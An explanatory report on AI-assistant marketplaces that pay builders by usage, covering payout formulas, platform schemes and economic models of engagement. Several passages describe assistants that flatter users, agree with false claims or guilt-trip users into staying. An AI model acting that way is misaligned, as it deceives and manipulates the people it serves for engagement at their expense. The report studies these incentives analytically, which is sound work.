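# Paying the builders of AI assistants by usage, and whether it makes the assistants chase engagement

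## What does it mean to pay an agent builder by usage?

An agent marketplace is a store or directory of AI assistants made by outside builders. A builder gives a general AI model a particular role, such as a tutor, a bookkeeping helper or a fictional pirate. Some marketplaces pay their builders, and one way to do this is by usage, so that a builder earns more when people send more messages or spend more credits. This makes business sense because people tend to use what they like. But people may also spend longer with an assistant that flatters them, that they struggle to put down, or that makes them feel guilty for leaving, and usage pay gives builders a financial reason to make one. There is little direct evidence on builders paid this way, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related fields such as video, apps and games.

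### The parties and what the builder controls

Usage-based pay involves four parties. The user chats with the assistant, and the builder, a hobbyist or a company, designs it. The platform runs the marketplace, collects the users' money, ranks and reviews the assistants, and pays the builders. The model provider supplies the model that generates the replies. One firm can be both platform and model provider, as OpenAI is with its GPT Store. Poe, a marketplace owned by the question-and-answer company Quora, instead offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Poe also pays the inference cost (the computing cost of producing each reply), which the builder would otherwise have to pay.

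Builders usually build around an existing model without changing the model itself. For a GPT, OpenAI's name for a customised assistant, the builder writes a name, a description, some opening prompts and instructions that apply to every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the builder can also upload up to 20 reference files, switch on tools such as web search, and connect the assistant to outside services. (Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, though existing ones still run.) Poe's *How to create a prompt bot* also describes a greeting message, a setting for how random the replies are, and an option to show users ready-made answers to tap after each reply. Poe also accepts "server bots", which give the builder far more control than written instructions do, because the builder's own code runs each time a user sends a message and can call several models before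 answering.

### Two separate meters

A platform can charge customers by usage without paying builders by usage, and vice versa. When OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024, users paid a flat subscription, but OpenAI promised in *Introducing the GPT Store* that American builders would "be paid based on user engagement". A firm could also sell replies by the word and pay its builders a salary. Under Poe's *Bot Monetization API*, a server bot can charge the user by the length of the question or the reply, so the user's bill and the builder's income rise together.

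Paying builders by usage while charging users a flat subscription matters because users lose the reason to stop that usage charges would give them. A subscriber pays nothing extra for the two-hundredth message of the evening, but the builder still earns from it, and the platform loses a little money if it covers inference.

### The payout formulas

Suppose a marketplace has 5,000 subscribers, who together send 1,000,000 messages a month. One builder's bookkeeping assistant has 1,000 users, who each send it 10 messages a month, or 10,000 in total. The users paste in long bank statements, so each message uses 8 cents' worth of their credits, or $800 a month in total. Thirty people subscribed to the marketplace because of this assistant.

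With a fee per message, the builder's payout is the fee times the number of messages, so a fee of half a cent earns the builder $50 for 10,000 messages. On Poe, builders set this fee themselves.

With a share of credits, the builder gets a percentage of what users spend, so at 10% the builder of the bookkeeping assistant earns $80. Real schemes can be more complicated. Isekai, a platform for interactive stories, adds a 30% markup to the cost of each reply and gives the creator a quarter of the markup. In an example from Isekai's *Creator Earnings System*, a reply costs 14.07 credits to produce, the markup is 4.22, and the creator gets 1.055, which is about one US cent of the 18 that the user pays. Input makes up 95% of the production cost in that example. A chat model's input normally includes the earlier conversation, so the creator would earn more from a reply late in a long chat than from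 an early one. The percentage can also depend on the kind of chat. Melting, a character-chat app, pays creators 6% of the credits that users spend in "affection mode" and 2.4% in "story mode".

In a payout pool, the platform instead fixes a total sum first and then divides it among builders by their share of total usage. If the pool is $10,000 and the bookkeeping assistant's 10,000 messages are 1% of the total, its builder earns $100. Andrometa, a small crypto project, describes a pool for AI personas that splits 40% of net subscription profit by messages from paying subscribers. Amazon has long used this method for books, but according to its *Royalties in Kindle+*, an author earns only the first time a subscriber reads a given page. This limits how much a book can earn from each reader. A conversation has no fixed length, so paying by message sets no similar limit.

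The fourth formula is a bounty for each new subscriber the assistant brings in. At $10 per subscriber, the builder receives $300. Poe started with a version of this, a share of the revenue from new subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Quora Launches Monetization for Creators of AI-Powered Bots*.

The second assistant in the example is a pirate captain for role-play. It has only 200 users, but each sends 300 messages a month, or 60,000 in total. The messages are short and use half a cent of credits each, or $300 in total. Four people subscribed because of it.

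| Payout formula | Bookkeeping assistant | Pirate captain |
|---|---|---|
| Half a cent per message | $50 | $300 |
| 10% of credits spent | $80 | $30 |
| $10,000 pool, split by share of all messages | $100 | $600 |
| The same pool, split user by user | $400 | $300 |
| $10 per new subscriber | $300 | $40 |

The pirate assistant earns its builder six times as much as the bookkeeping assistant does under a message fee, but less than a seventh as much under a bounty, even though nobody behaves differently.

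The fourth row of the table needs explaining. Music services have argued for years over two ways to split a pool, and Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, writes both down. Put in terms of assistants, let user $j$ send $\lambda_j$ messages in a month, let $\pi_{ij}$ be the fraction of them that go to assistant $i$, and let each of $m$ users contribute $\beta$ dollars to the pool. The pro-rata rule pays assistant $i$

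$$R_i^{pr} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \pi_{ij}}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\, m\beta,$$

and the user-centric rule pays

$$R_i^{uc} = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\,\beta.$$

The pro-rata rule puts all the money in one pot, so a person who sends 400 messages directs eight times as much of it as a person who sends 50. The user-centric rule divides each person's $2 only among the assistants that person used. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant's users send it 10 of their 50 monthly messages, and the pirate's users send it 300 of their 400. Under the user-centric rule, the bookkeeping assistant then earns 1,000 × 0.2 × $2 = $400 and the pirate earns 200 × 0.75 × $2 = $300. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) describes a proof of the general result that artists whose listeners are mostly heavy users earn more under pro-rata. Unequal subscription fees can also reverse which artist earns more. *Anonymized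 risk sharing* (2022) gives an example in which one listener pays $100 to hear musician A and nine listeners pay $1 each to hear musician B. Musician A receives most of the money under the user-centric rule, and musician B receives most of it under pro-rata.

When a builder is deciding what to change, total pay matters less than how much an extra message would earn. Suppose a pirate fan who sent 300 of 400 messages to the pirate now sends it 100 more. The message fee pays the builder another 50 cents, and the pro-rata pool pays about a dollar more. The user-centric pool adds 10 cents, because the pirate's share of that person's use rises only from 75% to 80%. The bounty adds nothing. If every assistant's traffic doubles, the pro-rata pool pays half as much per message, so no builder earns more. But a builder whose traffic stays flat while the others' grows loses money.

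### Engagement, sycophancy, compulsive use and manipulation

Engagement is how much people use an assistant, measured by things such as messages, session length and return visits. The pirate's 300 messages per user count as engagement whether those users are enjoying themselves or wasting their time.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The bookkeeping assistant is sycophantic if it agrees that a family holiday is a business expense because the user seems keen on the idea. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts toward the user's, from "social" sycophancy, which covers excessive praise and validation and may leave the judgement unchanged. Whether social sycophancy is a fault depends on the setting. For example, a pirate character does no harm by admiring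 the user's swordsmanship. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, covers only responses that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth, so it would miss much empty praise.

People use a product compulsively when they keep using it although they would prefer to use it less. *Problematic Online Dating*, a review of research on dating apps, distinguishes this from excessive use, where someone loses track of time or stays longer than intended. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) gives examples of compulsive use from teenagers who used Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. The most common theme in their reflections was a conflict between wanting to continue and feeling bad about how much they used it. Fifteen of the narratives (4.7%) described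 quitting and then coming back. These teenagers chose to write about the problem, so the figures don't show how common it is among users.

Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. A guilt trip, for instance, is manipulative but usually noticed by its target, which counts against the popular criterion of hidden influence. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow avoided this problem by accepting deception, pressure or playing on a supposed weakness as routes to manipulation. If a user types goodnight and the pirate replies that it will drown alone without its only friend, the reply fits his description. Rudinow's definition also requires an attempt to influence, which is hard to apply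 to assistants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four axes, beside incentives, covertness and harm. A builder may have written "make users feel bad about leaving", or may have tried ten greetings and kept the one with the longest chats. The user receives the same message either way, so for assistants it makes more sense to judge the means of influence and treat the builder's intent separately.

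Heavy use alone establishes none of the last three. A user may send the bookkeeping assistant ten messages because the first nine answers were wrong. A student may chat with a tutor for hours in the week before an exam and be glad of it. The best evidence comes from games and social media, so it is an analogy, but a close one. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* cites a large body of work in which high engagement did not imply harm, even among people who played for dozens of hours a week. *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction* also argues the converse, that a person can be addicted without being highly engaged. It treats withdrawal, relapse, conflict and problems in life as signs of addiction, and preoccupation with a game or a growing appetite for it as signs only of involvement. Questionnaires that mix the two can produce absurd results.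 *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* describes a satirical study that classed 69% of its real participants as addicted to spending time offline with their friends.

Flattery may well raise use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more. But someone has to read an assistant's replies to tell whether it flatters users, because heavy use alone doesn't show that it does.

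### What would count as drift

Drift here means a change in assistants' behavior caused by the pay rule. A store full of flattering assistants would not prove drift, because it could have at least three other causes. Flattering assistants may already have been popular, which would make their builders the most likely to sign up for payment. The platform may rank heavily used assistants higher, so users see more flattery even if no builder has changed anything. Or the underlying model may have changed. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ordinary chats and from GPTs on March 11, 2026, and any GPT that ran on them had to move to another model even if its builder did nothing.

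In September 2007 the Chinese portal Sina launched a scheme in which bloggers let it run advertisements on their blogs and received half of the revenue. In *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, Sun and Zhu (2013) compared 4,200 participants with 26,974 non-participants, before and after payment began, and found that popular content rose by about 13 percentage points more among the participants. Quality rose as well, so the changes that come with such payment are not always for the worse. Because bloggers chose whether to join, Sun and Zhu also matched participants with similar non-participants and ran several other checks for selection.

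The same design would suit assistants. Suppose that researchers put 100 false statements to each assistant and count how often it agrees. If the paid group goes from 20 to 35 after payment starts, and an unpaid group on the same models goes from 20 to 30, then the estimate of drift is

$$(35 - 20) - (30 - 20) = 5$$

points. The other ten belong to whatever affected both groups, such as a new model. Counting messages would not do as the outcome, since the question is what the assistants do to get them. Testing every assistant equally, however many users it has, keeps the ranking out of the result.

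Pay can also attract new builders who would never have made an assistant for free. Their assistants didn't exist before the payments began, so a comparison of the same assistants over time would miss them, and researchers would have to compare whole catalogues as well. Some schemes contain a rough comparison group. Isekai pays nothing for fan fiction, and nothing when users play with free credits, so its payments give only the creators of original stories a motive to lengthen paid conversations. But the two kinds of story differ in other ways, and researchers would still need records from before the payments began.

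## Which platforms have paid the builders of assistants by usage?

Amazon started paying outside builders based on customer engagement in 2017, several years before chatbots built on large language models became popular. OpenAI promised similar payments for its GPT Store and tried them with a few invited builders. Poe has a scheme that is now open to builders. Most of the other open schemes are on smaller platforms, where people buy credits to talk to fictional characters or play through stories.

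### Alexa Developer Rewards

Alexa is Amazon's voice assistant, and a "skill" is a program that an outside developer adds to it, such as a quiz or a workout. Through Alexa Developer Rewards, Amazon paid the developers of the most heavily used skills. The program began with games and spread to other categories. A year after the launch, Amazon added children's skills as the eighth category, according to its *Alexa Developer Rewards Program Expands to Skills for Kids*.

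Developers didn't apply for Alexa Developer Rewards. Each month Amazon picked skills from among the top performers in the eligible categories and emailed their developers an amount. Amazon's *Earn Money with Alexa Developer Rewards* lists minutes of usage, new customers, recurring customers and sessions among the measures but gives no weights, so a developer couldn't work out what an extra minute was worth. Amazon gave developers a dashboard of each skill's customers, sessions and spoken requests, so they could see whether a change had raised its use. It also advised them to keep customers "coming back to your skill again and again" by adding fresh content.

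Amazon's scheme worked more like a monthly contest than a fee, because a skill ranked just below the cutoff earned nothing. Extra minutes of use were therefore worth little to a developer far down the ranking, but possibly a lot to one near the cutoff. By the time Amazon added children's skills to the scheme, it had paid out millions of dollars to developers in 22 countries. Many had earned tens of thousands of dollars, and a few had earned more than $100,000. One developer, Gal Shenar, made over $25,000 in six months and had published more than 30 skills. Amazon picked Shenar as a success story, though, and the typical developer's income is unknown.

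Developers could also sell extras inside a skill, and could earn both rewards and sales income from the same skill. In December 2021 Amazon said it would move to an 80/20 revenue split for developers earning under $1 million (Wenzel, 2021, *Announcing Updated Benefits to Help Developers Make More Money With Alexa*). Even with full records of how skills changed, it would be hard to tell which changes came from the engagement payments and which from sales.

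Amazon ended the scheme in June 2024, apparently for financial reasons. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Stop Paying Developers to Create Apps For Alexa* (2024), Amazon began shrinking the pool of money in 2020, when it was trying to reduce Alexa's losses. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the paid developers' skills generally brought in little money. An Amazon spokesperson said that fewer than 1% of developers were using the programs it was closing, which also included free cloud-computing credits. That figure is weak evidence of how much developers wanted the money, because the scheme was designed to pay only the top performers.

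Alexa Developer Rewards is a close analogy for today's schemes, but the products it rewarded worked differently. The developer of a quiz skill mostly decided in advance what Alexa would say, whereas a language model writes a new reply to each user. The model can therefore flatter a particular person about a particular thing, which a fixed script can hardly do.

### The GPT Store's promise and pilot

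When OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, it said it would pay the people who built them. In January 2024, when users had made more than 3 million GPTs, it set the first quarter of the year as the date and left the criteria for later. On March 31, the last day of the quarter, a builder complained in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Does OpenAI keep its promises to the developer community?* (2024) that they had heard no details. Someone replied with OpenAI's latest update, which was about a test.

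Another forum thread, *What is the status with GPT store revenue share*, reproduces OpenAI's answers to common questions about the test. OpenAI had invited a small group of American builders "who have created popular and engaging GPTs", would pay them by usage, and was accepting no one else. It hoped to let more builders earn later, and promised more details when the program ended. The Decoder's *OpenAI's launches program to pay developers based on usage* adds that OpenAI didn't disclose who was taking part or on what terms. "Usage" could therefore have meant messages, minutes or users, and the choice can affect which assistants earn more.

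The pilot was also a poor test of whether payment changes what builders make. OpenAI chose builders whose GPTs were already popular and engaging, so any flattery in them may have predated the payments. OpenAI doesn't let builders read users' conversations with their GPTs, so a builder whose usage rose couldn't have used them to find out why.

OpenAI never turned the pilot into a general program. The builder of a top-rated GPT later asked how to earn from it in the forum thread *Monetizing Custom GPTS*. One reply said that revenue sharing was for "selected partners only, and no more". Another user suggested putting affiliate links in the answers. An affiliate link pays a commission when someone follows it and buys something, which gives the builder a reason to steer users toward a purchase, regardless of how long the conversation lasts.

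OpenAI is closing the GPT format. It first stopped personal accounts from creating new GPTs, then did the same for most large corporate workspaces on October 26, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, it will retire the remaining GPTs on December 11, 2026. Workspaces with an approved delay, and those that meet FedRAMP, a US government security standard, have until February 11, 2027. OpenAI wants builders to move their work to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps.

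### What the replacement plugins may earn

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* currently allow plugins to sell only physical goods. A florist's plugin, for example, can help someone choose a bouquet and then normally sends them to the florist's website to pay. Plugins can't sell subscriptions, digital content, tokens or credits, even indirectly through a free version that pushes a paid one. They also can't show advertisements or charge people extra for coming through ChatGPT.

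People who already pay for a service elsewhere may sign in through its plugin and use what they have paid for. If they ask for something their plan doesn't cover, the plugin may explain this and link to a page that describes the plans, but not to a checkout page.

The guidelines don't provide for OpenAI to pay builders by usage. If the pirate captain became a plugin, its builder could sell pirate hats through it but couldn't charge for more conversation. This removes most of the direct reward for long chats, though an indirect one may remain. A company that sells subscriptions on its own website gains if the plugin makes its customers less likely to cancel. OpenAI also offers to place plugins with strong practical value and high user satisfaction more prominently in the directory, or to suggest them to users. How much this encourages long chats depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction.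 If it counted return visits, for example, builders would have a reason to seek them.

### Poe's message price and subscriber bounty

Poe began its creator program in 2023 by paying builders to bring in new subscribers, and added a price per message some months later. Tech.co reported at the time that the subscriber payment could reach $20. At half a cent per message, a builder would need 4,000 messages to earn as much. According to *Poe Rolls Out ‘Price Per Message’ Generative AI Chatbot Monetization*, Poe first offered the message price only to builders in the United States. These builders set the price in compute points, which limit how much a Poe user can chat, and could convert the points they earned into cash.

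Poe's pages for creators describe both payments but give no amount for the subscriber payment, so the $20 figure may be out of date. According to Poe's *Creator Monetization*, the program's terms are on the main website, and builders whom the standard terms don't suit can ask for a custom arrangement.

The price a builder charges per message isn't always all profit. Poe pays for inference when a bot uses one of the platform's models, but some builders bring their own. Poe's *How we cover your costs* suggests that these builders can use the message payments to recover what the model costs them. Suppose the pirate captain's builder charges one cent for each of the 60,000 messages a month. If Poe covers inference, the builder keeps $600. If the builder runs the model and each reply costs 0.8 cents, the builder keeps $120 and earns 0.2 cents, rather than one cent, from each additional message.

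Long conversations can even lose such a builder money, because replies cost more to produce as a chat grows. If the price is flat, the builder may eventually prefer the user to stop or start a new chat. But Poe also lets the builder's code set the price of each reply, in units as small as a thousandth of a cent. The code reserves an amount from the user's balance, then charges the actual price once the reply is ready. A builder who raises the price as the chat grows no longer has this reason to want it to end, but the higher price gives the user more reason to stop.

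Usage on Poe can also help builders raise investment. Poe tells builders that meaningful usage is an important signal to investors, and offers to introduce successful developers who are raising funds to investors on a list it keeps. Investors may look at the same usage figures, and an investment could easily be worth more to a start-up than its earnings from messages.

### Wrtn's story apps

Wrtn, a company in Seoul, runs the largest of the credit-sharing schemes covered here. It has three apps for interactive stories: Crack in South Korea, Kyarapu in Japan and OOC in North America. A creator designs the characters, the rules of the world and the start of a plot, and the model tells the story in response to what each user does. Users get a few free credits and buy more when they run out. Every message costs credits, and longer or higher-quality replies cost more.

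According to *Wrtn*, a report by the investment-research firm Sacra, Crack and Kyarapu together brought in more than $8 million a month by April 2026 from fewer than 500,000 monthly users, or over $16 per user a month. Sacra infers that a small group of very engaged fans accounts for a disproportionate share of the revenue. If so, a creator who earns a percentage of spending depends on those fans too. Wrtn has raised the price of a message at least twice, which would have raised creators' income per message if their percentage stayed the same.

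Crack used to pay its creators in "reward cash" that they could exchange only for certain products. Since September 1, 2026, they have been able to convert their rewards into money, according to *지스타 간판 꿰찬 '크랙'···뤼튼 IPO 힘 싣는다* (유, 2026). In August, Wrtn had also begun paying a higher percentage to creators who keep a work exclusive to Crack for a set period. Wrtn can also present those works in its foreign apps, where they can earn more.

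At a games fair in November 2026, Wrtn's chief product officer said that dozens of creators on its Crack platform were receiving over 10 million won (roughly $7,000) a month. The best-paid creator in October was earning at a rate of more than 700 million won a year. *이세영 뤼튼 대표 "크랙, 단순 AI 콘텐츠 유통 넘어 플랫폼 수출"* (최, 2026) also reports the company's estimate that one person can build a story world in two weeks to a month. Wrtn was promoting the platform and spoke only of its successful creators. Even so, incomes of this size make it worthwhile for a creator to run a story as a full-time business, watching its figures and revising it.

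OOC also has a program called Originals, through which Wrtn buys a creator's story and publishes it as its own. The creator receives an upfront payment plus a share of the credits that users spend on the story. Only the share of credits rewards use after the purchase, but Wrtn picks stories that have already performed well, which gives creators a reason to raise usage beforehand.

A week after the cash conversions began, Wrtn announced limits for young users of Crack. The company plans to limit minors to three hours of use a day and 100,000 won of spending a month unless a guardian agrees to more (유, 2026, *뤼튼 ‘크랙’, 청소년 하루 3시간·월 결제 10만원 제한···보호정책 강화*). The spending limit would also cap the total that creators can earn from each minor without that consent.

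### Isekai Zero's published arithmetic

Isekai, or Isekai Zero in full, publishes more detail about its payments than the other platforms, and one of its published examples was wrong. The example is the reply that costs 14.07 credits to produce. An earlier version of the page promised the creator 10% of the 4.22-credit markup and gave the creator's earnings as 1.407 credits. But 10% of the markup is

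$$0.10 \times 4.22 = 0.422$$

credits. The page's figure of 1.407 is instead 10% of the production cost. Isekai later changed the creator's share to 25% of the markup, which comes to the 1.055 credits in the current version. If it had really been paying 0.422 credits, creators now earn two and a half times as much per reply. If it had been paying 1.407, the change cut their earnings by a quarter.

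According to Isekai Zero's *Transparency*, when a user spends 100 credits, which are worth $1, the company that runs the model gets 77 and the other 23 are Isekai's markup. From the markup, the creator gets 5.75 credits, the person who referred the user gets 1.15, and Isekai keeps 16.10. To earn $100, a creator therefore needs users to spend about $1,740 worth of credits. Users pay more than that in real money, because 100 credits cost about $1.10 on the website and $1.34 through the Apple and Google app stores.

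Under these terms, a creator's earnings depend much less on the number of messages than on what each one costs. Isekai estimates that a dollar buys up to 2,000 messages on a cheap model, DeepSeek 3.2, and the creator would earn 5.75 cents from all of them. At the cost in the worked example, five or six replies would earn the same amount. The user chooses the model, but the creator can also affect the cost somewhat, because the model reads the creator's description of the characters and plot before it replies. A creator could in principle earn more by writing a longer description, without making the story more engaging or more flattering.

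Isekai's prices also affect how users pace themselves. Model providers can keep a temporary copy of a conversation, called a cache, which makes the next reply cheaper. The copy expires after five minutes of silence. In an example from Isekai Zero's guide, a reply late in a very long chat costs about 1.01 credits with half of the input cached and 1.82 credits with none. The guide therefore advises users to answer within five minutes, and to take long breaks between sessions instead of many short ones. The discount rewards users for replying without a pause, whatever the creator has written. But the creator gets a percentage of the cost, and so in this example earns about 80% more if the reply follows a break.

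Isekai's advice to creators shows the clearest link between pay and longer use. Its first tip for maximizing earnings is to "create engaging storylines that encourage longer conversations". This doesn't show whether creators followed the tip, or how, since a good plot can keep people reading as well as a clingy character can.

### Smaller schemes

Melting has tried two additions to the credit shares described earlier. In the first, its staff choose "Rising Characters" for their well-crafted settings and positive response from users, and each character's creator receives an extra 5% of what users spend on it, according to Melting's *What is a Rising Character?*. The higher rate therefore depends partly on the staff's judgment of the work. Melting also advances the creator 4,000 credits against future earnings, with no penalty if the character never earns that much. The second addition was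 a temporary promotion that rewarded the creators of public characters according to monthly activity. It ran from March 1 to May 31, 2026, according to Melting's *Public Character Incentive Promotion End Date Notice* (2026).

YouWare lets people publish projects that can call AI models. When other users spend credits on a project, YouWare subtracts its own costs and gives the creator half of what remains, according to its *Creator Incentive Rules*. If the costs were 77 of every 100 credits, as at Isekai, the creator would get 11.5, twice Isekai's share.

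The role-playing platform Craft has drafted a plan that would let creators add a percentage of their choice, such as 2%, to the normal price of each message and receive all of the addition. Creators could turn these rewards into credits for using Craft, and might later be able to take them in dollars. A creator who set the percentage too high would risk losing users to cheaper stories. This gives some protection to users who compare prices, but probably less to those attached to one character.

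### Terms, dates and surviving records

| Scheme | What earns money | Who pays | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa Developer Rewards | A top rank by minutes, sessions, and new and returning customers | Amazon | 2017 to June 2024 | Ended |
| GPT Store pilot | Usage, by an undisclosed formula | OpenAI | 2024 | Never became general; most GPTs retire December 11 |
| Poe message price | Each message, at the builder's price | Users, through Poe | Announced in 2023, launched later | In Poe's creator terms |
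| Poe subscriber payment | Each new subscriber | Poe | From 2023 | In Poe's creator terms, without an amount |
| Wrtn's Crack | A share of user spending | Users, through Wrtn | Convertible to cash from September 2026 | Open |
| Wrtn's OOC Originals | An upfront sum and a share of credits | Wrtn and users | OOC launched in May 2026 | Open to stories that Wrtn selects |
| Isekai Zero | 5.75 of every 100 paid credits | Users, through Isekai | Share raised from a stated 10% to 25% of markup | Open |
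| Melting promotion | Monthly activity of public characters | Melting | March to May 2026 | Ended |
| YouWare | Half of credits spent, after costs | Users, through YouWare | Undated | Open |

None of these companies appears to have published data on how builders changed their assistants once they were paid. Amazon and Wrtn released totals and the incomes of top earners. OpenAI promised details at the end of its pilot but seems never to have released them. Most of the platforms must have usage figures to calculate payments, but a study of how the assistants changed would need records of the assistants themselves.

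Two of the schemes could still support a proper study. Melting switched its promotion on and off on known dates, so a researcher with copies of its public characters from February, April and July 2026 could check whether creators rewrote them while the money was available. Isekai reviews every edit to a public story before publishing it. If it keeps those submissions, it has a dated record of what creators changed before and after it altered their pay.

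## Why would pay by usage change what a builder makes?

Without records of how paid builders changed their assistants, the reasons to expect a change come mostly from economic theory. Economists and computer scientists developed that theory for teachers, building contractors, video makers and search engines, so applying it to builders of AI assistants is an analogy. The exception is an episode at OpenAI, which involves an AI assistant but no paid builders. In the theoretical models, usage pay can make an assistant better or worse, depending largely on whether people use it more because it helps them or for some other reason.

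### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

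Their starkest result concerns a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. Without a bonus, the contractor is still willing to do a certain amount of work and, having no preference between speed and detail, will divide it as the owner asks. If the owner offers any bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed, because only that earns extra money. The best contract of the kind they study is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus.

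A marketplace that pays by message is in a similar position to the owner. It can count the bookkeeping assistant's messages exactly, but it can't easily tell whether the advice in them was right.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding the measured task gets stronger if work on one task makes the other easier. For example, a builder who rewrites confusing instructions may make the assistant both more popular and more accurate.

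### A model of one builder

Suppose a builder can put effort $q$ into making an assistant useful and effort $h$ into hooks. A hook is anything that raises use without helping the user, such as empty flattery or a guilt trip at bedtime. Each unit of usefulness adds $a$ to usage and each unit of hooks adds $b$, so usage is $aq + bh$. The platform pays $p$ for each unit of usage, and effort costs the builder $(q^2 + h^2)/2$, which means that each further unit is more tiring than the last. The builder's profit is

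$$p(aq + bh) - \frac{q^2 + h^2}{2}.$$

One more unit of usefulness earns $pa$ and costs $q$, so the builder keeps improving the assistant until $q = pa$. By the same reasoning, $h = pb$. If each unit of usefulness is worth $v$ to the user and each unit of hooks does harm $d$, then the user's benefit is

$$vq - dh = p(va - db).$$

Pay by usage therefore helps users only if $va$ is greater than $db$. The size of the payment doesn't affect which is greater, but doubling it doubles the resulting benefit or harm.

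The table uses a payment of 0.5 and invented numbers for the bookkeeping assistant and the pirate captain. The last column covers the case where the pirate's hooks are nearly harmless.

| | Bookkeeping assistant | Pirate captain | Pirate with mild hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage from usefulness, $a$ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Usage from hooks, $b$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Value of usefulness, $v$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm from hooks, $d$ | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
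| Effort on usefulness, $q$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effort on hooks, $h$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Benefit to the user | 1 | −2.5 | 0.2 |

The pirate's builder does the same work in both columns, and the platform records the same usage. Only the harm differs, and researchers know least about that number. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that after discussing a real conflict with a sycophantic model, people were surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a sycophantic chatbot made participants' behavior less polarized on average. The harm from flattery evidently depends on the kind of conversation, and can be little or none.

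So far the model leaves out the competition for effort that drives the contractor result, because pay raises $q$ and $h$ together and the builder never neglects usefulness. To include it, add $cqh$ to the cost, so that work on hooks makes work on usefulness more tiring. Suppose also that the builder takes some pride in the assistant and would put in $k$ units of usefulness for no pay. When the builder does some of both, the efforts become

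$$q = \frac{k + p(a - cb)}{1 - c^2}, \qquad h = \frac{p(b - ca) - ck}{1 - c^2}.$$

With $k = 2$, $c = 0.5$ and the original pirate's numbers, pay has the following effects.

| Pay per unit of usage | Effort on usefulness | Effort on hooks | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | −9.3 |

A small payment improves the pirate, because the builder is already working on usefulness and hooks aren't yet worth the effort. Once pay rises above 0.4, hooks become worthwhile and usefulness declines. A builder with twice as much pride wouldn't turn to hooks until pay reached 0.8. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) reaches a related conclusion, that companies do best to hire managers who care especially about whatever is hard to measure. The companies can then pay strongly for measured results without the unmeasured work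 suffering. But a marketplace open to anyone can't choose its builders this way.

Engagement hooks may not take much of an agent builder's time. It takes a minute to add a line telling the pirate character to end every reply on a cliffhanger, and the builder can still spend hours on the plot. But a hook can still conflict with the quality of a reply. An assistant that follows an instruction to agree with the user can't also correct the user's arithmetic.

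### When people use more than they want to

The usefulness of a message is easier to define than to observe, because people don't always do what they would choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

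Their model gives each user two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the last item. The other thinks ahead, and its preferences are the ones that count as what the user really wants. After each item, the user still has an appetite for more with probability $\sigma$, which they call the content's span. Separately, the impulsive side carries on regardless with probability $\mu$, which they call moreishness. Let each wanted item be worth $x$, and let the time it takes be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. Then the average session length $T$ and the user's average net gain $S$ are

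$$T = \frac{1}{1-\sigma} + \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}, \qquad S = \frac{x-1}{1-\sigma} - \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the later items, which take time but give the user nothing. The user's thoughtful side also decides whether to start a session, and doesn't start one if it expects $S$ to be negative.

Put in terms of the pirate, let a wanted reply be worth 1.5.

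| Version of the pirate | Replies wanted | Extra replies | Total | Gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Some pull to continue | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Stronger pull | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Longer and better plot | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two versions have the same average session length and earn the same under a message fee, even though one benefits users substantially and the other doesn't benefit them at all. If the builder strengthened the pull any further, users would stop opening the app, and usage would fall from 15 to zero. A builder who adjusted the pull and watched only session length would see steady improvement up to that point.

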